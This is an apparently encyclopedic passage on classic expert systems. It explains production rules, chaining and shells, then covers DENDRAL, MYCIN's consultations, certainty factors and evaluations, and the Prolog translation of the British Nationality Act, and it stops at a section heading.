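# Expert systems: advisory, diagnostic and planning programs and the knowledge they hold

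## What an expert system is and how it works

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by reasoning over explicitly stated specialist knowledge. Knowledge engineers usually draw that knowledge out of human experts, case by case, and write it in a form the program can use. Researchers at Stanford University built some of the earliest expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. In the 1980s, businesses and governments used them for practical jobs such as finding faults in machines, judging benefit claims and configuring computer orders.

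Published definitions share this core but differ in what they add to it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes programs that apply "substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) adds that the problems must be ones people generally accept as difficult. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the medical program MYCIN, adds that the program must be designed so that people can understand it and new knowledge is easy to add.

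A car that will not start is far too easy a problem to need an expert system, but it is small enough to work through by hand. Three rules will do:

1. If the lights are dim and the engine does not crank (the starter motor does not turn it over), then the battery is flat.
2. If the engine cranks and gets no fuel, then the tank is empty.
3. If the battery is flat, then recommend recharging it.

### The parts

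Each line above is a production rule, an if-then statement. When a rule's conditions hold, the program adds the rule's conclusion or takes its action. The three rules make up the knowledge base, the stored facts and rules about the field. They stay the same for every car.

The working memory is the part that changes. It holds what the system currently treats as true of the car being diagnosed, for example that the lights are dim and the engine does not crank. *Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers* (Dabrowski and Fong, 1991) calls it the context file. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the working memory and adds the conclusions that follow to that memory. It contains no information about cars. A user interface shows the driver questions and results, and an explanation facility shows how the program reached those results.

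The rules are mostly heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail. Rule 2 is one, because a blocked fuel line would produce the same signs as an empty tank. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm that is certain to open the safe eventually, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that is much faster but not guaranteed to work. Dabrowski and Fong point out that engineers could in principle describe a machine so completely that a program could calculate the cause of any breakdown. Engineers seldom have that much information, so they rely on what experienced people have noticed.

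### Forward and backward chaining

An inference engine can work through rules in two directions. Forward chaining goes from known facts to whatever follows from them. Suppose the driver has typed in that the lights are dim and the engine does not crank. On its first pass, the inference engine compares every rule with the working memory. Both conditions of rule 1 hold. Rule 2 fails because the car's engine does not crank, and rule 3 cannot fire yet because the working memory does not include the fact that the battery is flat. Rule 1 therefore fires and adds "the battery is flat" to the working memory. On the second pass, that new fact satisfies rule 3, which adds the recommendation to recharge. A third pass yields nothing new, so the process stops.

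Here only one new rule applied at each pass. In larger systems several may apply at once, and the inference engine needs a policy for choosing among them. Specialists call this choice conflict resolution. One common policy prefers the rule with the most conditions, on the assumption that it fits the case most closely. Dabrowski and Fong illustrate this with ten rules for assembling a factory machine. Two rules for choosing a motor match a cooled room with a concrete floor, but one also has a condition about noise regulations. Those regulations apply in that factory, so the engine chooses the more specific rule and the quieter room gets its own motor.

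Backward chaining runs the other way, from a goal to the facts that would establish it. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the driver should recharge the battery, and the working memory starts empty. The inference engine looks for a rule that concludes "recommend recharging" and finds rule 3, whose condition is a flat battery. Establishing that condition becomes the new goal. Rule 1 concludes that the battery is flat, and its first condition concerns the lights. No rule concludes anything about lights, so the program asks the driver whether they are dim, and the driver answers yes. The program then asks whether the engine cranks, and the driver answers no. Rule 1 now succeeds, then rule 3, and the program prints its recommendation.

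The driver had to answer two questions, and neither was about fuel, because no chain of rules leads from fuel to recharging. If the driver had answered that the lights were bright, rule 1 would have failed, and the program would have stopped after that one question because no other rule could conclude that the battery was flat.

The system still skips the fuel question even when it has to find every possible cause. It must then try rule 2 as well as rule 1, but the driver has already said that the engine does not crank, so rule 2 fails on an answer already in the working memory. The system asks about fuel only if the engine cranks. A forward-chaining program, by contrast, works on the facts it has at the start, so someone has to decide beforehand which facts to collect. This hardly matters with three rules, but it matters a good deal when there are several hundred and some answers depend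 on laboratory tests. The builders of MYCIN, which mainly chained backward, sometimes called it an evidence-gathering program.

The same rules and facts support the same conclusions whether a program chains forward or backward, but the program behaves differently while reaching them. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, thought forward chaining preferable in one respect, because an expert could more easily predict how a new rule would affect the program.

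The order of the rules can matter too. Many backward-chaining programs search depth-first, following one line of reasoning to its end before starting another. A knowledge engineer who expects flat batteries to be the most common problem will therefore put rule 1 before rule 2.

Users also leave some questions unanswered. A driver phoning from the office may not know whether the lights are dim. Buchanan lists several possible responses, including stopping, inferring the missing fact from others, using a default value, guessing, and carrying on without it. Many systems also attach numbers to their rules to show how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, as MYCIN did with its certainty factors.

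### Explanations and shells

Because the program works through separate rules, it can display them. If the driver asks why the program wants to know about the lights, it can print rule 1, which it is trying to satisfy, and the goal that rule serves. If the driver asks afterwards why it recommended recharging, it can trace the rules back from the recommendation to the driver's own answers. Recharging followed from the flat battery by rule 3, and the flat battery followed from dim lights and a silent starter by rule 1. Dabrowski and Fong describe this as "playing back" the sequence of inferences. The record is accurate but limited. The program cannot explain why a flat battery should stop an engine from cranking, because none of the three rules contains that explanation.

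Removing the three rules leaves a working program with an inference engine, an interface and an explanation facility, but no knowledge of any subject. This program is called a shell. Adding rules about washing machines makes it an expert system for washing machines.

An early case shows how much labour this could save. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Its builders took MYCIN and replaced its rules about infectious diseases with 55 rules about lungs, drawn from a specialist using 100 selected cases. This took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the knowledge engineers'. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert ones about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match on severity.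 The comparison measured how well PUFF reproduced expert judgement, but did not test whether that judgement was right.

### Three types of system and three kinds of knowledge

The driver might put three different questions to a program about the car, and they correspond to three types of expert system.

A diagnostic system infers the hidden cause of observed findings or faults ("What is wrong with it?"), as Rules 1 and 2 do. An advisory system recommends a course of action, or answers a question, for a person who then decides ("What should I do?"). Rule 3 does this, leaving the decision to the driver. A planning system assembles actions or parts into an arrangement that meets a goal within constraints ("Which steps should I take, and in which order?"). The three rules cannot do this. A planner would need a description of the available actions (borrow cables, find a second car, connect the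 batteries, start the other engine), including what each one requires and what it changes. It would then have to build a sequence that ends with the car running, perhaps before nine o'clock and without buying anything.

The third question requires a different kind of work from the first two. Dabrowski and Fong distinguish expert systems that select a solution from a list from those that construct one out of pieces. Diagnosis usually means selecting, because someone has listed the possible faults in advance. Nobody can list every plan in advance, because the number of combinations grows too fast, so a planning program has to construct its answer. Programs that do this tend to be larger and to need more computing. The boundaries between advice, diagnosis and planning are not sharp. The car program, for example, diagnoses in order to advise. Specialists have proposed finer divisions, which a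 later section covers.

A second classification sorts the knowledge inside a system. Declarative knowledge consists of statements of fact, which a program can use in more than one way. For example, a program can use "The battery powers the starter" to help explain why an engine does not crank, and to predict that a new starter will not help if the battery is dead.

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, stored as steps or as the order in which to do them. An example is knowing how to test a battery by switching everything off, setting a voltmeter to direct current, touching the probes to the two terminals and reading the voltage. *Expert Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Systems Analysis and Synthesis*, illustrates the difference between declarative and procedural knowledge with a car navigator. The map is declarative, and the instructions to turn left or right are procedural.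 The device can work out an almost unlimited number of routes from one map, whereas a list of turns describes only one journey.

Metaknowledge is knowledge about the system's own knowledge, including what it contains, how it is organised, and when to use each part. The advice to try the quickest test first is an example, because it concerns the order of tests rather than batteries or fuel. With this advice, the program asks about the lights, which the driver can check at a glance, before it suggests taking the fuel line apart. A knowledge engineer can build in such advice by giving rules numerical priorities or by writing meta-rules, which are rules about when to use other rules. Sometimes the advice is only implicit in the order of the rules. Production rules do not always fit into one class of knowledge. Rule 1, for example, can be read as a statement about cars or as an instruction to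 the program, and a later section covers that dispute.

### The contrast with conventional programs

A programmer could have written the car example as an ordinary program that tests the lights, then tests for cranking inside the first test, and prints the advice inside the second. It would give the same answers, but its knowledge about cars would exist only in the arrangement of its instructions, mixed with the commands that read the keyboard and write to the screen. A mechanic could not check that knowledge without learning to program, and a programmer adding a new fault would first have to work out where in the sequence it belonged.

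Dabrowski and Fong find four differences between expert systems and conventional programs. An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that controls the work, states that knowledge declaratively, computes by manipulating symbols such as "battery flat" more than by arithmetic, and can explain its actions. *Knowledge Based Systems* (1985), a set of lecture slides, sums up the approach as, "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know." A conventional program remains the better choice for payroll, where people can analyse every factor beforehand and write down a procedure that always works. Expert systems suit problems with incomplete information and no known procedure.

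The separation is less clean than the maxim suggests. Buchanan concedes that the line between knowledge and method is not always sharp, and MACSYMA, a program for algebra and calculus from the same period, held nearly all its knowledge in its methods. Adding a rule can also interfere with existing ones. If the car program is given a fourth rule, that a flat battery more than six years old needs replacing, it may recommend both recharging and replacing an old battery. Somebody has to notice the conflict and decide which rule takes precedence. Even a knowledge base of moderate size can contain many such interactions, which is why Dabrowski and Fong expected long-term maintenance to be difficult.

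### Search, DENDRAL and the claim for knowledge

Expert systems also differ from the artificial intelligence of the 1950s and early 1960s, when many researchers hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work on any subject. The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver, developed by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues. Given a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted moves, it searched for a series of moves leading from one to the other. The number of possibilities in such a search grows very quickly. Stefik and colleagues calculate a practical limit of about ten factorial candidates, or 3.6 million, which a computer can check in a day at 25 milliseconds each. Ten factorial is the number of ways to put ten things in order, and checking every order of eleven things would take about eleven days.

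DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965 as a study of how scientists form hypotheses. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues recount in *DENDRAL* (1993) that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a suitable scientific problem, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons, breaks its molecules into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. A chemist then tries to infer the whole molecule's structure from these masses. Lederberg also had a practical interest in the problem, since he was helping NASA plan instruments to look for signs of life on Mars.

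The same atoms can join up in a great many ways, and DENDRAL narrowed the possibilities in three stages. A planning program first looked for patterns in the spectrum that pointed to particular groups of atoms, and listed groups that the molecule must or must not contain. A generator then built the possible molecules. Lederberg had devised the original algorithm for molecules without rings, and the team later extended it to molecules with rings and proved that it produced every structure the rules of chemical bonding allow, each exactly once. When a partial molecule broke a constraint from the lists, the generator dropped it, which also ruled out every complete molecule that would have grown from it. Finally, a testing program predicted the spectrum that each remaining candidate would produce, compared it with the real one and ranked the candidates by the fit.

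Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session with the generator. A chemist supplies the formula (twelve carbon atoms, fourteen hydrogens and one oxygen) and nine other pieces of information, for example that the oxygen is attached to a ring of five carbons and that there are no rings of three or four. The program first treats the five-carbon ring as a single atom, does the same for two pairs of double-bonded carbons, and finds 18 ways to connect the pieces. It then expands the ring back into its atoms, which gives 29 structures, and expands the pairs, which gives 47 complete molecules. The chemist can then add constraints or judge the candidates by eye.

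Much of the program's chemistry came from outside the original team. Once the program ran, Lederberg showed it to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, who saw at once how poor its answers were. The developers asked him what he knew about the problem that was missing from the program. He assigned specialists from his laboratory to help Bruce Buchanan add that knowledge, and one of them worked with Buchanan almost daily. This collaboration became the pattern for knowledge engineering. The work is slow because, as Feigenbaum puts it, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and much of the knowledge has never appeared in a textbook.

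From this experience Feigenbaum concluded that a program's problem-solving power is "primarily a consequence of the specialist's knowledge", and only secondarily a result of its method of inference. The field was built on this claim. He and his colleagues had already judged general problem solvers "too weak" to support high performance. They argued that human skill also carries over only slightly from one speciality to another; a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

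Feigenbaum's best evidence is a single chemical problem. With knowledge of mass spectrometry alone, DENDRAL would have generated more than 1.25 million candidate structures for one compound. When the team added a simple theory for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct structure remained. Feigenbaum reports seeing similar effects dozens of times afterwards. This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the generator stayed the same while the knowledge and the data changed.

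The method mattered too. DENDRAL could safely discard candidates because an algorithm guaranteed that its generator had considered all of them. Newell described the program as built around a search that chemical heuristics had shaped. DENDRAL's knowledge was also narrow. When working from instrument readings, it rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules that its chemists had studied closely. Lindsay and colleagues, Feigenbaum among them, grant that one project's success, at a time when general systems were failing, could not settle which approach was better. They also leave open whether DENDRAL was the first expert system, since Newell considered MYCIN the first.

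### Buchanan's three marks

By 1981 there were enough expert systems for Buchanan to identify utility, performance and transparency as the three features that distinguished them from the rest of artificial intelligence.

Utility means that the task matters to somebody. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, lacks utility even if it solves it perfectly, because no laboratory needs the answer. Buchanan thought utility the least important of the three criteria and half admitted that this was a personal bias. He called performance the hallmark of an expert system. The system has to solve problems at something like a specialist's level, so it needs the knowledge that separates specialists from novices as well as the general principles of the field. Transparency means that a person familiar with the problem can follow the program's reasoning, even if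 the program doesn't think as an expert does. Buchanan used this criterion to exclude statistical programs that perform well on important problems, because going back over their algebra gives a user little insight.

The car program meets the transparency criterion but fails the other two, since any driver could do as well without it. Large systems were slow to build. One of Buchanan's colleagues estimated that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once its builders had found and corrected the errors, and at that pace a system could cover only a small part of its subject. It also had little information about the limits of what it covered. If a user describes an electric car with dim lights and a motor that does not turn, the car program's three rules will produce a recommendation to recharge the battery. That may be good advice, but nothing in the program indicates that the car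 has no engine to crank.

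## MYCIN: advising doctors on antibiotics

MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised hospital doctors on drugs for serious infections. It first covered bacterial infections of the blood, and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, give the example of a heart patient who develops an infection after surgery and whose doctor does not specialize in infectious disease. A blood sample may show within 12 hours that bacteria are growing, but the laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours, sometimes more, to identify them. The doctor therefore often has to choose a drug before knowing which bacteria are present. Davis and colleagues also cite a finding that a quarter of people in the United States received penicillin in one year, and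 that almost 90 per cent of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

MYCIN had about 200 production rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. In short form, one of them runs:

> If the organism is Gram-positive, round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. The 0.7 is the rule's certainty factor. Specialists in infectious disease supplied the rules and their certainty factors.

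### A consultation from start to finish

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a run on the case of a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had already treated without the program's help. The run took 43 numbered questions, nearly all of which came from an attempt to apply one rule.

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe calls this the goal rule. If some organism requires treatment and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, the program lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. If nothing needs treating, it tells the doctor so.

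MYCIN always begins by asking for the patient's name, age, sex and race, because doctors were annoyed when a consultation did not start with these basics. It always asks for laboratory results next. This patient has one culture in progress, of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and nobody has seen any organism in it under the microscope, so the program checks for organisms that might be present but unseen.

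For each fact it may need, MYCIN has a list of the rules that could establish it. The list for unseen organisms includes rule 545, which has six conditions: the infection is meningitis, no organism is visible on the stain, the infection is bacterial, the patient has not had neurosurgery, the patient is more than ten days old, and the patient caught the infection in hospital. Each condition that the program cannot yet decide becomes a subgoal.

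To determine whether the patient has meningitis, the program asks about symptoms such as persistent headache, then about signs a doctor has observed, such as a stiff neck or seizures. The answer to both is yes. It also asks about tuberculosis, rashes, contact with contagious disease, and the cells, protein and glucose in the spinal fluid. Seven rules are relevant to whether the infection is bacterial, and the last certainty factor the program prints for them is 0.98.

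By question 35, only one condition of rule 545 remains open, and MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. He did, so the rule fires and adds evidence for four organisms, including *E. coli* at 0.75, *Klebsiella* at 0.5 and *Staphylococcus* at 0.3. The program then tries the other rules on the list, because any of them might add evidence for or against an organism. For rule 578, it asks whether the patient has serious burns. He does, and this adds to the evidence for *Pseudomonas* from rule 545.

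Finally, the program prints a list of four organisms that treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. The list does not include *Staphylococcus*.

Two design choices shape the order of MYCIN's questions. The program first asks the doctor for anything a laboratory might have reported, and uses its rules only if the doctor does not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. It also widens each subgoal, so when a rule mentions *E. coli*, it collects all the evidence about the organism's identity. Davis and colleagues accepted that this sometimes gathers more evidence than a rule needs, because it keeps questions on one topic together.

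Plain backward chaining could still make the program look stupid. If a rule had a condition about pregnancy near its end, MYCIN would work through the earlier conditions for a male patient before reaching the one that ruled it out. The builders therefore added a check for any condition already known to be false, and a few forward-chaining rules for matters of definition. One such rule records that the patient is not pregnant as soon as the doctor types "male". The builders also wrote a few metarules to reorder or shorten the list of rules, but seldom needed them.

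### From organisms to drugs

The goal rule starts a separate procedure to choose the treatment, rather than inferring it the way other rules infer an organism. For each organism, MYCIN has a table of drugs with the proportion of samples at Stanford's hospital that each drug had worked against in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, the table in Shortliffe's account gives 0.96 for gentamicin and two other drugs, and 0.65 for carbenicillin. Another hospital could substitute its own figures, and test results from the patient's bacteria override the table.

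Choosing the best drug for each organism separately could leave the patient taking four drugs. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how the later version of MYCIN avoided this. It ranked the drugs for each organism, proposed combinations, and tested each combination as a whole. It tried a single first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then moved to lower-ranked choices.

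MYCIN prompts the user for the meningitis patient's allergies, kidney function and weight, which is 70 kilograms. It recommends 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours (50 milligrams per kilogram) and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours (1.7 milligrams per kilogram), and warns against mixing the two in one bottle. The user then requests an alternative without ampicillin, and MYCIN suggests gentamicin with penicillin. It rates the two plans as equivalent because each combines one first-choice drug with one third-choice drug.

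MYCIN infers hidden causes from findings, but it counts as an advisory system because its top goal is to recommend a treatment. It identifies organisms only as far as the choice of drugs requires, and in this case it never decided which of the four was responsible. An unlikely organism could still enter the list if missing it would be dangerous. The doctor could reject any drug and see what followed. Davis and colleagues designed the program as a tool for physicians, not a replacement for their reasoning.

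### Certainty factors

A certainty factor ranges from -1, for a conclusion the evidence has disproved, to 1, for one it has established. Both rules and facts have certainty factors. A doctor who is fairly sure of an answer can type a 6 after it, and the program stores this as 0.6.

Suppose that, for the streptococcus rule, the Gram stain is certain, the round shape has a certainty of 0.8 and the growth in chains has a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN uses the lowest of these values, 0.6, for the conditions as a whole. It multiplies this by the strength of the rule, 0.7, and records a certainty of 0.42 that the organism is a streptococcus.

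If a second rule contributes 0.3 to the same conclusion, MYCIN increases the total by 0.3 of the gap between 0.42 and certainty, which is 1. The gap is 0.58, so the total becomes 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.594. In general, factors X and Y combine to X + Y(1 - X), and the order makes no difference. Simply adding the factors would let several modest pieces of evidence push the total past 1.

The meningitis case shows the same arithmetic. Rule 545 supports *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.75, but MYCIN recorded 0.74, as it would if the rule's weakest condition had a certainty of about 0.98.

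The original version of MYCIN kept separate totals for belief and disbelief in a conclusion, and subtracted the second from the first. With 0.594 for belief and 0.2 for disbelief, the result was 0.394. A single contrary finding could therefore cancel most of the support for a conclusion. If a lot of evidence had raised belief to 0.99, one rule against the conclusion at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.19.

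The builders changed the formula in 1977 and used the new version in EMYCIN, the shell they made from the program. *Certainty Factor Combination*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas, explains it. When two factors have opposite signs, the program adds them and divides the sum by one minus the smaller absolute value. The streptococcus now gets (0.594 - 0.2) / (1 - 0.2), or about 0.49. In the more extreme case, 0.19 divided by 0.2 gives 0.95, so the large body of evidence keeps most of its weight.

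The difference between 0.19 and 0.95 matters even more because MYCIN treats a condition at 0.2 or below as false. If the growth in chains stood at 0.2, the streptococcus rule would contribute nothing. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's results in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, and the closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives two practical reasons for the threshold. Once a condition fails, the program need not ask about the remaining ones, which shortens the consultation. The threshold also keeps MYCIN from recommending treatment for too many diseases, since a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every one. The exact figure was arbitrary, and rule writers learned to work around it. Two rules at 0.1, for example, combine to 0.19, so the condition they support still counts as false.

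### The quarrel with probability theory

MYCIN's builders first tried to combine uncertain evidence using probability theory. They gave it up partly because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, needed more numbers than the specialists could supply. Instead, they asked the simpler question of how much more strongly a specialist believed a conclusion after learning that the conditions held. For supporting evidence, the answer roughly measures the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes.

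This can put conclusions in the wrong order. Suppose a finding raises the probability of one organism from 50 to 60 per cent, and of another from 5 to 35 per cent. Doubt about the first falls by a fifth, giving a factor of 0.2, and doubt about the second falls by nearly a third, giving about 0.32. The second organism therefore gets the higher score although it is less likely, and the first does not exceed the threshold.

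The formula for combining rules also works as if each rule's evidence were independent. A high fever and a high white cell count both reflect the severity of an infection, so the evidence they provide partly overlaps. If one rule uses the fever and another the cell count, each with a certainty factor of 0.5, MYCIN arrives at 0.75 even if the second adds almost no new information, because the inference engine can't detect the overlap.

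*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) compared the scheme with probability theory, and Buchanan and Shortliffe later conceded that their theoretical justification had been flawed. They defended overlapping rules on practical grounds. Nobody could know in advance which tests a patient would have had, and a program that relied on one item of evidence for each conclusion would fail whenever that item was missing. Overlapping rules let the program reach the conclusion from other evidence, but when all the data were present, they counted the same evidence twice. To limit this, rule writers put related findings into a single rule where they could and lowered the factors on rules that overlapped, a solution Buchanan and Shortliffe called "not entirely satisfactory".

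Some evidence suggests that the damage was small in MYCIN's own field. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of their book, reports tests by William Clancey and Gregory Cooper, who replaced the program's fine scale of certainty factors with much coarser ones. The recommendations hardly changed. The program only had to separate organisms worth treating from those it could ignore, which is much easier than getting their probabilities right, and one drug often covers several organisms. Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted that the scheme sorted conclusions into rough groups, and that rankings within a group meant little. They also came to see the factors as measures of importance, which combined the likelihood of an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated.

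### Asking WHY and HOW

At question 35 of the sample consultation, the user typed WHY before answering. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine which unseen organisms might be causing the infection. It then listed the five conditions of rule 545 that it had already established, the one it had not, and the conclusion that would follow if that last condition were true.

A WHY answer draws on the goals and rules the program is working through at that moment. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of goals and rules. When the user typed WHY twice at the question about burns, the first reply showed the rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*, and the second showed the goal rule, which required the program to identify the organisms.

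With the HOW command, the user can ask about a particular statement in an earlier reply. When the user asked how MYCIN had established that the patient was more than ten days old, it replied that his age had been given as 34 in answer to question 2. When asked how it knew the infection was bacterial, it listed the seven rules with their numbers. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the record MYCIN uses to produce these answers. For every goal, the program stores whether it asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and which condition made each of the others fail.

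MYCIN could also use the failures to explain why it had rejected a possibility. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle reproduces an exchange in which a user asks why the program had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN cites a rule that could have supported streptococcus and shows that it failed because the organism was not round.

The program could do all this without understanding free English. Its builders wrote the rules using about 60 basic functions. Each function had a template for turning it into a sentence, and the program filled in the blanks. When users typed questions after a consultation, the program looked for keywords.

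These explanations, like the car program's, went no further than the rules. Some rules had a sentence of justification and a journal reference attached, which MYCIN could print but not use in its reasoning. Clancey later criticised the rules for leaving out the medical reasons and the diagnostic strategy behind them, a criticism discussed in a later section.

### Three evaluations

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases, and the doctors on the project were impressed, but they wanted better evidence than their own approval. In the first formal study, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved just under 75 per cent of it. The second study used another 15 cases and ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford. The program had improved in the meantime, but approval was again about 75 per cent.

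The team had hoped for 90 per cent approval. But nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of one another's advice, so the team could not tell whether 75 per cent was poor. The judges also knew that they were assessing a computer. One objected that the computer could not adequately gauge how sick the patient was, and that a doctor would have to see such a patient to do so. The forms took so long to fill in that some judges returned them more than a year later.

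Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with these problems in a study of meningitis. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records to include different kinds of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN and one was the treatment the patient had actually received. The others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. All worked from the same written summaries.

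Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own prescription for each case and rated the ten others, for a total of 800 ratings. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
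|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, almost ten points below MYCIN. Five of the seven missed organisms came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues thought the program's thoroughness helped in such cases. It checked every risk factor, so it would not omit a question about a subtle clue to tuberculosis, such as a headache lasting a week.

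MYCIN failed to win majority approval from the judges in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone. One patient had meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In the other two cases, one of group B streptococcus and one of *Listeria*, most judges preferred two drugs. Penicillin would have covered the organism responsible each time, so the disagreement was about how far to cover other possible organisms. By contrast, the doctors who had treated the ten patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

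With only ten cases, one patient could move a prescriber's score by ten percentage points. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but MYCIN's lead over the best faculty specialist was only two ratings out of 80. A later analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, found that two judges picked at random would disagree about a prescription roughly four times in ten. He also scored the judges' own prescriptions against one another, as far as the data allowed. The judges averaged about 70 per cent, and half of them did better than MYCIN.

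The study therefore supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed for meningitis about as well as specialists did. It does not show that the program outdid them, or that patients would have fared better with it. Because the study used summaries that doctors had already prepared, it also did not test how the program would perform with a busy doctor entering the information. None of the three studies measured whether the explanations helped anyone make a better decision.

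### Out of the hospital, into other fields

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its knowledge base in 1978, a year before the meningitis study appeared in a medical journal. Buchanan and Shortliffe attributed the decision to what they had learned about introducing such a system into clinical work, not to the quality of its advice.

Their accounts show several difficulties. Doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions in each consultation, when many had never used a keyboard. They could not volunteer a decisive fact, and might have to wait while the program pursued a line of inquiry they knew would fail. MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, and its drug tables needed continual updating as bacteria became resistant. Yu and colleagues listed the cost, the legal implications and the effect on patient care as open questions. Nobody could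 establish which of these mattered most without a trial on the wards.

MYCIN's inference engine stayed in use longer than its medical knowledge, as part of the shell EMYCIN. Builders used EMYCIN for the lung program PUFF and for SACON, which advised engineers on structural analysis and worked with every certainty factor set to 1. Certainty factors spread to other shells, and according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*, they became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

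EMYCIN suited problems with a fixed list of possible answers and evidence from a single point in time. It was a poor fit for watching a patient's condition change, for work that had to follow a strict sequence of steps, and for finding a combination that satisfies several constraints at once. Buchanan and Shortliffe's example of the last kind was MYCIN's own procedure for choosing drugs, which had never run on the rules.

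## Advice from written law: the British Nationality Act program and tax assistants

Legal rules are usually already in writing, so a program that advises people on citizenship or tax can take its knowledge base from the statute. The main work is translating that text, whereas MYCIN's builders had to question specialists because many of its rules had never been written down.

The best-known early example covers the British Nationality Act 1981, which redefined British citizenship and came into force on 1 January 1983. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London, including the logician Robert Kowalski, turned most of the Act into rules. They chose it because it was controversial, largely self-contained and so new that it had no case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages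 in July and August 1983 without help from a legal expert. The full translation came to about 500 rules. The group's microcomputer could run only about 150 of them, enough to cover the ways of becoming a citizen.

### Section 1(1) as a rule

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Being settled broadly means living there with no time limit on the stay.

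The team wrote this in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog rule, or clause, has one conclusion and any number of conditions. In short form, the clause for section 1(1) runs:

> X acquires citizenship on date Y under section 1(1) if X was born in the United Kingdom on Y, the Act was in force by then, and X had a qualifying parent on that date.

The variables X and Y can stand for any person and any date. Other clauses define a qualifying parent. One covers parents who are British citizens on the date in question, and another covers parents who are settled. Two more state that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent, facts that human readers of the Act already know but that must be written into the program.

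The team's first version of the clause concluded only that X is a British citizen, without a date or a section number. They found this inadequate when they reached section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they are not already citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2). The program therefore had to record which provision made someone a citizen.

The team had to make more changes to the rules when it reached later sections. Under section 50, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Parenthood could therefore change over time, so the team had to revise every rule with a condition about parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error. Once they had hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy to make.

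### A consultation about Peter

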